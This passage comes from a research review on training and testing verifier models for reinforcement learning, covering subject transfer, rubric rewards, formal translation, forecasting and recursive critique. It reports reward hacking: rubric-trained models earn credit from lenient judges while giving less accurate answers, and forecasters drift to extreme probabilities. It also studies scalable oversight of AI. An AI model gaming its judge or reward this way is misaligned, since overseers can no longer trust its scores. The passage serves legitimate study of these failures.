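| The subject | A verifier trained on algebra checks biology | Fewer errors than an untrained copy of the same model, in a subject absent from training |
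| The standard of correctness | A verifier trained on proofs checks engineering estimates | Few errors on kinds of fault that the training labels never marked |

Two domains can use the same mathematics but have different standards of correctness. Physicists routinely replace sin θ with θ when the angle is small. In a proof, the same step is an error unless the author shows that the difference doesn't matter. A verifier could follow every step of both arguments and still apply the wrong standard to one of them.

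### Matching an answer or finding a fault

Many models that researchers call verifiers, including those Huang and colleagues tested, only check whether the generator's answer means the same thing as the known answer. Such an *answer matcher* accepts Solution C as readily as Solution A. *Fault finding* means judging the reasoning without a known answer. A model that matches chemistry answers has to treat NaCl and sodium chloride as the same substance, but it doesn't need to be able to find mistakes in a chemical argument.

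In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an answer matcher to extend RLVR beyond mathematics. They searched about 5 million items from the web for questions with human-written answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro picked out about a million with short, checkable answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote eight solutions to each question, and the researchers dropped the questions it always or never got right. This left about 230,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, finance, the social sciences and the humanities.

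The verifier has 1.5 billion parameters and started as a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. It was trained on Gemini's solutions and its judgments of them, and it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. One problem is to find the work needed to push a box across a floor. The known answer is 4.9 J, and the generator gave the equivalent 4.9 N·m. A rule-based checker rejected this answer, but the verifier accepted it.

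On a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, the verifier agreed with Gemini 78.7% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the rules. The sample contains only answers that Gemini accepted, so it can reveal completeness errors (rejecting correct answers) but not soundness errors (accepting wrong ones). A verifier that accepted everything would score 100%. Gemini had also supplied the training labels, so the figure partly measures how well a small model reproduces Gemini's judgments. The training data covered all these subjects, so the test doesn't show that the verifier transfers to a new one.

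*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests answer matchers on both right and wrong responses. Its 3,989 questions come from university courses and academic competitions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B answered each one. Two annotators compared every response with the known answer, and a third person reviewed their labels. Annotators then checked another sample of 200 questions per subject, with agreement scores between 0.88 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

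The table shows results when the verifier read the whole response and had room to write out its reasoning. Li and colleagues report accuracy and recall. The precision figures are estimates based on those two numbers and the overall share of correct responses (45%).

| Verifier | Accuracy | Recall | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B, trained to match answers | 90.1% | 85.5% | about 92% |
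| Verifier from *General-Reasoner* | 79.0% | 93.0% | about 70% |
| Qwen3-8B, a general model | 84.4% | 90.8% | about 78% |
| Qwen3-14B, a general model | 91.1% | 93.7% | about 87% |

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers are strict and general models are inclusive. A strict verifier rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects correct ones in an unfamiliar form, while an inclusive one accepts more of both. The two 8-billion-parameter models fit this description, but the verifier from *General-Reasoner*, which is also specialised, was the most lenient of the four. By the same estimate, it accepted about a third of wrong responses, which couldn't be inferred from its agreement with Gemini. Qwen3-14B had higher accuracy and recall than xVerify-8B, so training a model to match answers doesn't guarantee an advantage over a somewhat larger general model.

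xVerify-8B accepted 96.5% of correct responses in chemistry but only 55.8% in mathematics, perhaps because a correct formula can take many forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) looked at answers such as equations, matrices and piecewise functions. In 168 cases, a common rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference answer, and human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of them. Strong general models can therefore match complicated answers quite well, but these results don't show whether they could find a mistake without the reference answer.

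### Doing without an answer matcher

If a known answer is available, training may not need a model to compare it with the generator's answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced a method called VeriFree, in which the generator's own probabilities provide the reward:

1. The generator reads a problem *x* and writes its reasoning *z*, but stops before giving an answer.
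2. A program inserts the reference answer *y*\* after the reasoning.
3. The reward is the probability that the generator would have written that answer itself, *R* = *p*(*y*\* | *x*, *z*).

Suppose that after a certain chain of reasoning, the generator would give the right answer 60% of the time. Ordinary RLVR samples one answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. VeriFree gives 0.6 every time. The average reward is the same, and Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's training signal is no noisier than RLVR's, and usually less noisy.

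The reward also controls how strongly training teaches the generator to write the reference answer. In one example, the reasoning concludes that 7 apples are left, but the correct answer is 6. Some earlier methods would still train the generator to write "6" after this reasoning, which teaches it to ignore its reasoning. In VeriFree, "6" has a low probability after such reasoning, so the reward is low and the example has little effect on training.

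The two methods are equivalent only if there is one correct way to write the answer. If the generator ends a sound argument with "80" half the time and "80 dollars" the other half, VeriFree gives a reward of 0.5, whereas a good answer matcher would always give 1. Zhou and colleagues report that one reference answer is still enough for the generator to learn from.

A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored about the same on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics, whether it was trained with VeriFree or by reinforcement learning with a specialised verifier. Its score rose from 33.3% to 46.9% with VeriFree and to 47.0% with the verifier. VeriFree did better in engineering (41.8% against 38.1%) and worse in philosophy (29.5% against 31.9%). VeriFree doesn't need a second model in memory during training.

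This weakens one argument for a general verifier. If the only purpose is to train a generator on questions with known answers, a learned answer matcher may add very little. But VeriFree doesn't produce a model that can check solutions to new problems. It also fails on solutions like C, as the answer key does.

### New generators and harder problems

Several verifiers have worked with generators they didn't train with. The critic from Chen and colleagues improved a much larger Qwen model, and Juneja and colleagues tested their verifier with models from several developers. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) makes verifiers out of short Python programs. Its checks, learned from GPT-4.1's outputs, often worked on other models' outputs, raising F1 by up to 54.4 points, though in a few cases they brought no gain or did slight harm. A program has fewer ways than a neural network to pick up a particular model's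 style, so neural verifiers may not transfer as well.

Results from Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that a verifier can work with a new generator but do worse than one trained for it. They trained judges to compare solutions and used the judges to reward a generator. Judges trained on the generator's own solutions gave better results than judges trained on solutions from elsewhere. They also beat GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without this training.

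Harder problems are a more serious obstacle. Zhang and colleagues' verifier, trained on grade-school problems, improved results on competition problems, but they didn't compare it with one trained on competition problems. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) makes this comparison, using scores from 7-billion-parameter verifiers to weight a vote among sampled solutions to hard geometry problems.

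| Method | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 42.9% |
| Verifier trained on easy and medium problems | 46.2% |
| Verifier trained on easy, medium and hard problems | 53.4% |

The verifier that had never trained on hard problems achieved a little under a third of the gain. Size didn't make up for missing training, since an untrained 32-billion-parameter model reached only 47.3% as the verifier, while the same model trained on all three levels reached 57–58%. The need for hard training problems is awkward for a verifier meant to judge work at the limits of a generator's ability, because correct labels are hardest to get for those problems.

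### Subjects absent from training

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest tests of fault finding outside mathematics. Fifteen language models wrote solutions to problems from four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators marked the first faulty step in each solution and discussed disagreements in up to two further rounds. The final set has 3,595 solutions.

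The task and scoring are the same as in ProcessBench, and the verifier does not see the correct answer to the problem. Sun and colleagues also ran the models on ProcessBench to measure how well each checks mathematics. The general models in the table were not specially trained as verifiers and answered without extended reasoning.

| Model | Mathematics | Science and logic | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
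| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained on mathematics | 78.3 | 37.4 | 40.9 |
| Universal-PRM-7B, trained on mathematics | 77.8 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| VersaPRM (8B), trained on other subjects too | 51.5 | 34.1 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.5, general | 72.7 | 50.1 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, general | 79.8 | 55.4 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, general | 83.4 | 63.8 | 19.6 |

The best mathematical verifier lost more than half its score when tested on science and logic problems. The general models also fell by 20 to 25 points, so these problems are probably harder to check. That would account for about half of the mathematical verifier's fall. The rest suggests that much of what it had learned was specific to mathematics.

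Lack of knowledge is part of the explanation. When the first error in a solution was a false claim about the world or the subject, the four best step verifiers missed it 67% of the time on average, while the four best general models missed it 29% of the time. A model can follow an argument about enzymes without knowing that one of its premises is false. VersaPRM scored 44.3 in biology, compared with 33.6 for the best mathematical verifier, which is much larger.

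General models have a different weakness, which is that they sometimes reject correct steps. In 42% of faulty solutions, GPT-5.5 objected to a correct step before it reached the real fault. Extended reasoning raised its average score from 50.1 to 58.9. Despite this weakness, someone who needs a verifier for science today would probably do better to prompt a strong general model than to use a smaller one trained on mathematics. This is also a reason to build a foundation-level verifier from a large model that already has the relevant knowledge.

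Another test shows which kind of error increases. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports how a 7-billion-parameter math verifier did on six subjects in the MR-Ben set. The results for three of them are below.

| Subject | Accuracy on faulty solutions | Accuracy on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.5% | 71.1% |
| Physics | 24.4% | 71.8% |
| Biology | 13.2% | 86.1% |

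The verifier was more lenient on subjects further from the one it was trained on, so its acceptances are unreliable in unfamiliar subjects. Further training on planning problems raised its accuracy on faulty biology solutions to 18.4%, but lowered its accuracy on correct ones to 75.7%.

*GPRM* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter step verifier for mathematics that scored 0.71 on mathematics problems, 0.67 on MMLU-Pro and 0.65 on programming, but only 0.58 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If guessing would score 0.5, as in most tests that compare a correct response with an incorrect one, 0.58 is only slightly better than chance. A general reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.59 on the same questions, so the low score may be due more to their difficulty than to the verifier's training.

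Artificial data has transferred less well so far. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a verifier on symbolic reasoning problems whose steps a program could label. On ProcessBench, the verifier's score rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. The steady rise suggests that the verifier learned something general, but 19.2 is far too low for practical use.

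### A medical verifier that checks mathematics

A verifier trained on another subject can also transfer surprisingly well to mathematics. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a step verifier on medical reasoning. They took correct answers to medical questions and had language models insert errors, such as an invented test result or a treatment that ignores the patient's history. 86 physicians reviewed the examples. The training set has 6,870 questions, each with a correct and a corrupted solution.

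Zheng and colleagues conclude that transfer between medicine and mathematics is asymmetric. Their medical verifier, based on Qwen3-8B, never trained on step labels from mathematics, yet its score on ProcessBench rose from 10.8 to 55.3. That beat six of the nine mathematical verifiers they compared it with, although the best of those scored 73.1. On medical solutions, the best mathematical verifier found only 31.7% of the faulty steps, while the medical verifier found 75.7%.

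However, the starting score of 10.8 probably understates what Qwen3-8B could already do. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the same model scored 59.3 on ProcessBench when they asked it only to name the first faulty step, and 75.7 when it could reason at length. Zheng and colleagues instead had the untrained model mark each step with only a plus or minus. Medical training may therefore have taught the model how to express mathematical knowledge it already had.

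Training made the model better at telling faulty steps from correct ones, beyond changing how readily it objects. On PRMBench, another mathematical test, Zheng and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models at settings where both accepted about 98% of correct steps. The trained model caught 24.7% of faulty steps, compared with about 8% for the untrained one, but still missed about three-quarters of them.

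The same training gave very different results with another starting model.

| Starting model | Score on medical reasoning | Score on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2 | 25.2 |

The Llama verifier was the best of the three in medicine and by far the worst in mathematics. A developer could not have predicted the mathematics result from the medical scores. The starting model's existing knowledge seems to matter a great deal, so evidence that one verifier transfers may not apply to another trained on the same data.

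### When a different rule decides what is wrong

Medicine also comes closest to testing whether a verifier can apply a new standard of correctness. A medical solution can be faulty even if every statement in it is true, for example because it recommends a drug without checking for allergies. Mathematical proofs can have gaps too, but training on mathematics doesn't teach a verifier to count a missing safety check as an error. The mathematical verifiers did poorly on medical solutions, but the subject changed along with the standard, so the results don't show how much the new standard contributed.

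Zheng and colleagues came closer to isolating it by leaving certain types of error out of the verifier's training data. Leaving out examples of missing safety checks lowered the share of those errors the verifier caught by 20 percentage points, compared with leaving out the same number of similar examples. For missing prerequisite steps, the drop was 7 points. When trained on all the data, the verifier caught 69% of missing safety checks and 53% of missing prerequisite steps, compared with 97.5% of altered numbers.

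These figures suggest that the verifier would catch close to half of the missing safety checks without any examples of them. So it learns something general about faulty medical reasoning, but it needs examples to learn part of the standard. All the errors in this study were deliberate, and an omission made by deleting a step may be easier to catch than one a model makes naturally.

A stricter test would keep the solutions the same and change only the standard of correctness, for example by asking a verifier to judge the same calculation first as a proof and then as an engineering estimate. If its verdicts changed correctly, it would have learned to apply the standard it was given instead of memorising one.

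### Does the verifier transfer, or only the recipe?

Wu and Raghunathan's gains in science came from a verifier trained on science problems, which shows that the training method transfers. Testing whether a trained verifier transfers would involve training it on mathematics, freezing it and trying it on science. The difference matters in practice because the method, even if it works in every field, still needs reference solutions or other labels in each new one.

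Improvements in the generator are also often mistaken for evidence that the verifier works in a new domain. The generator from *RL Tango* also did better outside mathematics, but that doesn't show how often its verifier was right there. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026) trained models on geometry problems with rewards for intermediate goals, and its 7-billion-parameter model then gained 12.1% on AMC problems in general mathematics. The paper attributes this gain to a "verification mechanism" learned from geometry, although the test measured how well the model solved problems. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on integration problems improved from 34.7% to 39.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but the test didn't involve a verifier.

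A generator can improve in new subjects without a verifier that understands them. Ma and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from every subject and another on mathematics alone. The first model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 47.7% to 58.9%, and the second's rose from 47.7% to 56.9%. Training on mathematics alone therefore produced most of the gain. Some of that gain came from the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, and some may have come from habits that help in every subject, such as working in steps and stating a clear answer.

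The type of verifier may also need to change between subjects. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared four types across 14 domains. Generative verifiers that judged the whole solution were the most reliable and improved results in every domain. Generative verifiers that judged each step weren't competitive, although step labels have often helped in mathematics.

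## Can a verifier be trained where there is no answer key?

The medical verifier that transferred to mathematics was trained on questions with known correct answers. Many tasks in law, medicine, research and long-form writing have no such answers. Experts may disagree about what is right, the result may take years to appear, or an answer may be good in some ways and poor in others. Besides training verifiers on expert examples, developers have tried to get labels from written marking criteria, documents, formal proofs and later events.

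### Are olympiad proofs hard to verify?

OpenAI's researchers described their 2025 olympiad result as progress on hard-to-verify tasks. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu of the OpenAI team contrasts proofs, which take some effort to evaluate, with problems that have one correct number. But in the same interview, her colleague Alex Wei says mathematics is a good testing ground because people can agree more easily about a proof than about a poem.

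Some critics object to calling proofs "hard to verify" because, in principle, anyone can translate a proof into a formal language and have a computer check it. Success with proofs may therefore be weak evidence of success on tasks with no such test. Defenders reply that the phrase only means much harder than comparing two numbers, which is true of a proof several pages long.

The two sides mostly disagree about which kind of difficulty matters. An olympiad proof takes a lot of work to check, but experts who take the time usually reach the same verdict, whereas two lawyers can study an argument for a week and still disagree. The olympiad result is therefore some evidence that training can work when checking is laborious, but not that it can work when experts disagree about the standards.

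### A short legal argument

Suppose that a lease requires tenants to report damage "within a reasonable time". A tenant finds a leak on 1 March and reports it on 15 March. A model argues that the tenant has kept to the lease:

1. The tenant reported the leak after 10 days.
2. In an earlier case, a court held that reporting damage after three weeks was reasonable.
3. Ten days is less than three weeks, so this tenant's report was also made within a reasonable time.

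Step 1 is wrong, because the delay was 14 days. This doesn't affect the conclusion, since 14 days is also less than three weeks. Step 3 has a more serious fault. The earlier case was about a cracked window, which didn't get worse over three weeks, whereas a leak does more damage every day. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about how much this matters.

### Written rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for marking an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using reference answers as a guide. An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall counts for 0.9. Another model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

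(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

A rubric for the legal argument might have two essential criteria, quoting the lease's requirement and giving the correct delay. It might also have an important criterion, citing an earlier case, and a pitfall, promising that the tenant will win. The argument avoids the pitfall and meets every other criterion except the correct delay, so its reward is 2.6/3.6, or 0.72. Correcting the delay would raise the reward to 1, even though the comparison with the window would still be weak.

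In another version, which did best overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench after different kinds of training on 3,500 other HealthBench prompts. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians.

| Training | HealthBench score |
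|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rewards from a judge with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rewards from a judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |

Even without a reference answer, a rubric raised the score by about eight points over a judge with no guidance. A reference answer added almost four more, so the best results still depended on a person or a stronger model having answered the question well. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, which also gives this method an advantage. On a multiple-choice science test, the gain over a judge without a rubric was much smaller, at most 7% in relative terms.

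In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains are real. They trained a Qwen model of the same size with rubric rewards and had a panel of three stronger models check the judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as in Gunjal and colleagues' work, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

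A better judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. After medical training with the better judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. When it judged overall quality without them, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

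Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics went to criteria that check whether something is present. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong, so rubrics tend to miss faults their writers didn't anticipate. The panel's members are language models too, and may share some of the judge's blind spots, although they agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other.

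### Looking up the evidence

A verifier can also have an advantage over the generator, such as more time, more tools or access to documents. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen generator to answer from memory. A 32-billion-parameter verifier compared each answer with passages from web pages collected in advance. The generator received a reward of 1 if the verifier found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

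In long answers, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Biographies shrank from 30 claims to 13.6 on average, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). The claims the generator dropped were mostly false. When a judge instead scored overall quality without looking anything up, the share of false claims rose to 65.4%, so access to the documents helped.

The all-or-nothing reward also harmed other abilities less than a reward for the share of claims that the documents supported. The share-based reward reduced false claims to 40.6%, but it lowered the model's score on a test of general chat from 54.7 to 42.2. The all-or-nothing reward lowered that score only to 53.9.

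In the legal example, the tenant's dated letter contradicts step 1, and the court's decision confirms step 2. No document contradicts step 3. A verifier that only checks for contradictions accepts anything the documents don't cover, including invented facts.

*DR Tulu* (2025) uses a stricter test for research reports. A judge rates how well the cited passage supports each claim (fully, partly or not at all), and a claim that needs a citation but lacks one loses credit. This would catch many unsupported facts. But a passage can support a claim and still be wrong, and step 2 would get full credit even though the case is a poor comparison.

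Evidence also helps only if the verifier uses it. *MARCH* (2026) warns that verifiers tend to check whether an answer is consistent with itself instead of comparing it with the source. It addresses this by withholding some information from the checking model.

### Translating into a formal language

If someone can translate an argument into Lean, Lean can check every step with near certainty, which makes formal proof an attractive source of labels. The translation is the weak point, because Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant.

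*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often Lean accepts a translation that gets the meaning wrong. Its best-equipped system translated 227 university-level mathematical statements, and Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed. Two judge models from different families agreed that the meaning was right for only 57.7%. People then reviewed the translations the judges had rejected and confirmed that 23.8% of all the statements had passed Lean with a translation error. When the system could use Lean's error messages, many more translations passed Lean, but nearly half of the increase came from translations that failed the test of meaning.

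*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example of how this happens. A textbook might state that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, leaving mathematicians to assume that the set is not empty. The empty set is compact but has no points, so a function on it has no maximum, and a Lean translation that leaves out the condition "not empty" is false. A correct proof of the textbook theorem would then fail the check, which is a completeness error. In a pilot study, 19% of translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

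Soundness errors are a bigger concern for training a verifier. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs step by step, and experts compared the translations with what the students had written. They found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps, a rate about ten times as high. Most often, a small mistake stopped the Lean version from compiling and the system silently fixed the mistake, so Lean checked a better step than the student had written. A verifier trained on such labels would learn to accept some of the errors it is supposed to find.

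These results also weaken the argument that proofs are easy to verify because a computer could check them. Someone still has to check the translation into a formal statement, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that finding many defects in these statements requires understanding what they mean, which current automatic tools can't do.

Outside mathematics, translation can still be useful because it forces us to state an argument's assumptions. Step 3 of the legal argument follows only if we add a premise, for example that a delay acceptable for one kind of damage is acceptable for every kind. Most lawyers would object to this premise once they saw it written down, but Lean would accept it as an assumption and confirm that the conclusion follows.

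### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers become checkable later. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained language models to forecast events that would be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. Each evening, a model searched the web and gave probabilities for 500 events. The next evening, a program looked up what had happened and calculated the reward,

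−(*p* − *z*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *z* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On average, this rewards honest probabilities. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 60% earns −0.24 on average, while a forecast of 100% earns −0.40.

Three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters generally became more accurate over eight days of training. But Han and colleagues discarded an average of 35.65% of the questions because no outcome could be retrieved by the scheduled time. If postponed or slowly reported events differ from the rest, the models learn less about them. The researchers leave longer delays to future work, and outcomes in law or medicine can take years.

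A single outcome is also poor evidence of how good the reasoning was. Suppose one attempt carelessly forecasts 95% and another gives a well-researched 60%. If the event happens, the careless attempt scores −0.0025 and the careful one −0.16, so GRPO favours the careless attempt on that question. Careful forecasting scores better only over many questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes can drift toward forecasts of 0% or 100%, and describes this as a likely sign that they have stopped searching and reasoning properly.

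Training on old records avoids waiting for outcomes. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) trains a model to estimate the value of treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reward is +100 if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies and 0 at every step before that. But a patient can survive a bad decision or die after a good one, and the record doesn't show what would have happened with another treatment.

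*Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts its rewards for cases in which the outcome is still unclear. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether rewards for final outcomes teach a model to gather information properly or to take shortcuts, and studies this in simulated cases where the best decision is known.

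Citations give researchers a large supply of past outcomes. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained models to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. The model also reached 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended.

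This judge read only titles and abstracts, so it couldn't have checked whether the results were right. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, and a flawed paper can get a lot. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), which used citations to train a generator of research ideas, calls them a noisy proxy for how widely other scholars take up a piece of work.

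For the legal argument, the outcome would be a court's decision. If the tenant won because the landlord already knew about the leak, all three steps would earn a reward, including the one with the wrong date. If the two sides settled, there would be no decision to learn from.

Once the model corrects the date, the argument could pass all of these checks. The documents support its facts, Lean accepts it with the added premise, and the tenant may win for another reason. A rubric would catch the weak comparison only if its writer had thought of it. Combining the sources would remove many errors of fact and logic, but the verifier could still accept bad analogies.

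### Who verifies the verifier?

Most of these methods rely on another model to apply the rubric, compare the answer with documents or translate it into Lean. That model can also be wrong, and each model added to check the last would need checking too.

The usual reply is that checking gets easier at each level, because confirming a reported fault takes less skill than finding it. DeepSeek's meta-verifier and *RLAC*'s validator both depend on this idea. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 people and five tasks, each with 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered the questions. Others wrote critiques by reading two answers and then giving their own. At the next level, people also read two critiques before answering.

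People at each higher level see more of other people's work, so the study also took majority votes among enough critiques to roughly match the total effort of one critique of critiques.

| Task | One answer | One critique | Majority vote of critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
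| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Accuracy rises at every level, but most of the last level's gain disappears when effort is equal. The average advantage over a majority vote is about 1.6 percentage points, or one question in 64. The participants were also answering the question again with more material, so the study doesn't isolate the task of confirming a reported fault.

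The results were weaker when people checked AI models. On mathematics questions too hard for most participants, people scored 43.8% alone and 68.8% when they critiqued answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 63.3%. Their accuracy rose to 70.3% with a second level of critique but fell to 65.6% with a third. Wen and colleagues report that the AI models of the time had notable difficulty with higher levels of critique.

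The reply therefore has some support in mathematics, exam questions and simple matters of fact, where an answer key, an expert or a reference work can settle whether a fault is real. In law, clinical judgement and research assessment, it is still mostly an assumption. The reply also applies only to faults that someone has reported.

Suppose a critic in the legal example objects that the earlier case concerned a window. Anyone can confirm this in a minute by reading the court's decision, but deciding whether the difference matters is no easier than judging the original argument, because it is the same question. A developer could ask ten lawyers and, if seven accept the comparison, train the verifier to give that step a score of 0.7. This would at least teach the verifier where experts disagree, but people would again have to supply the labels.
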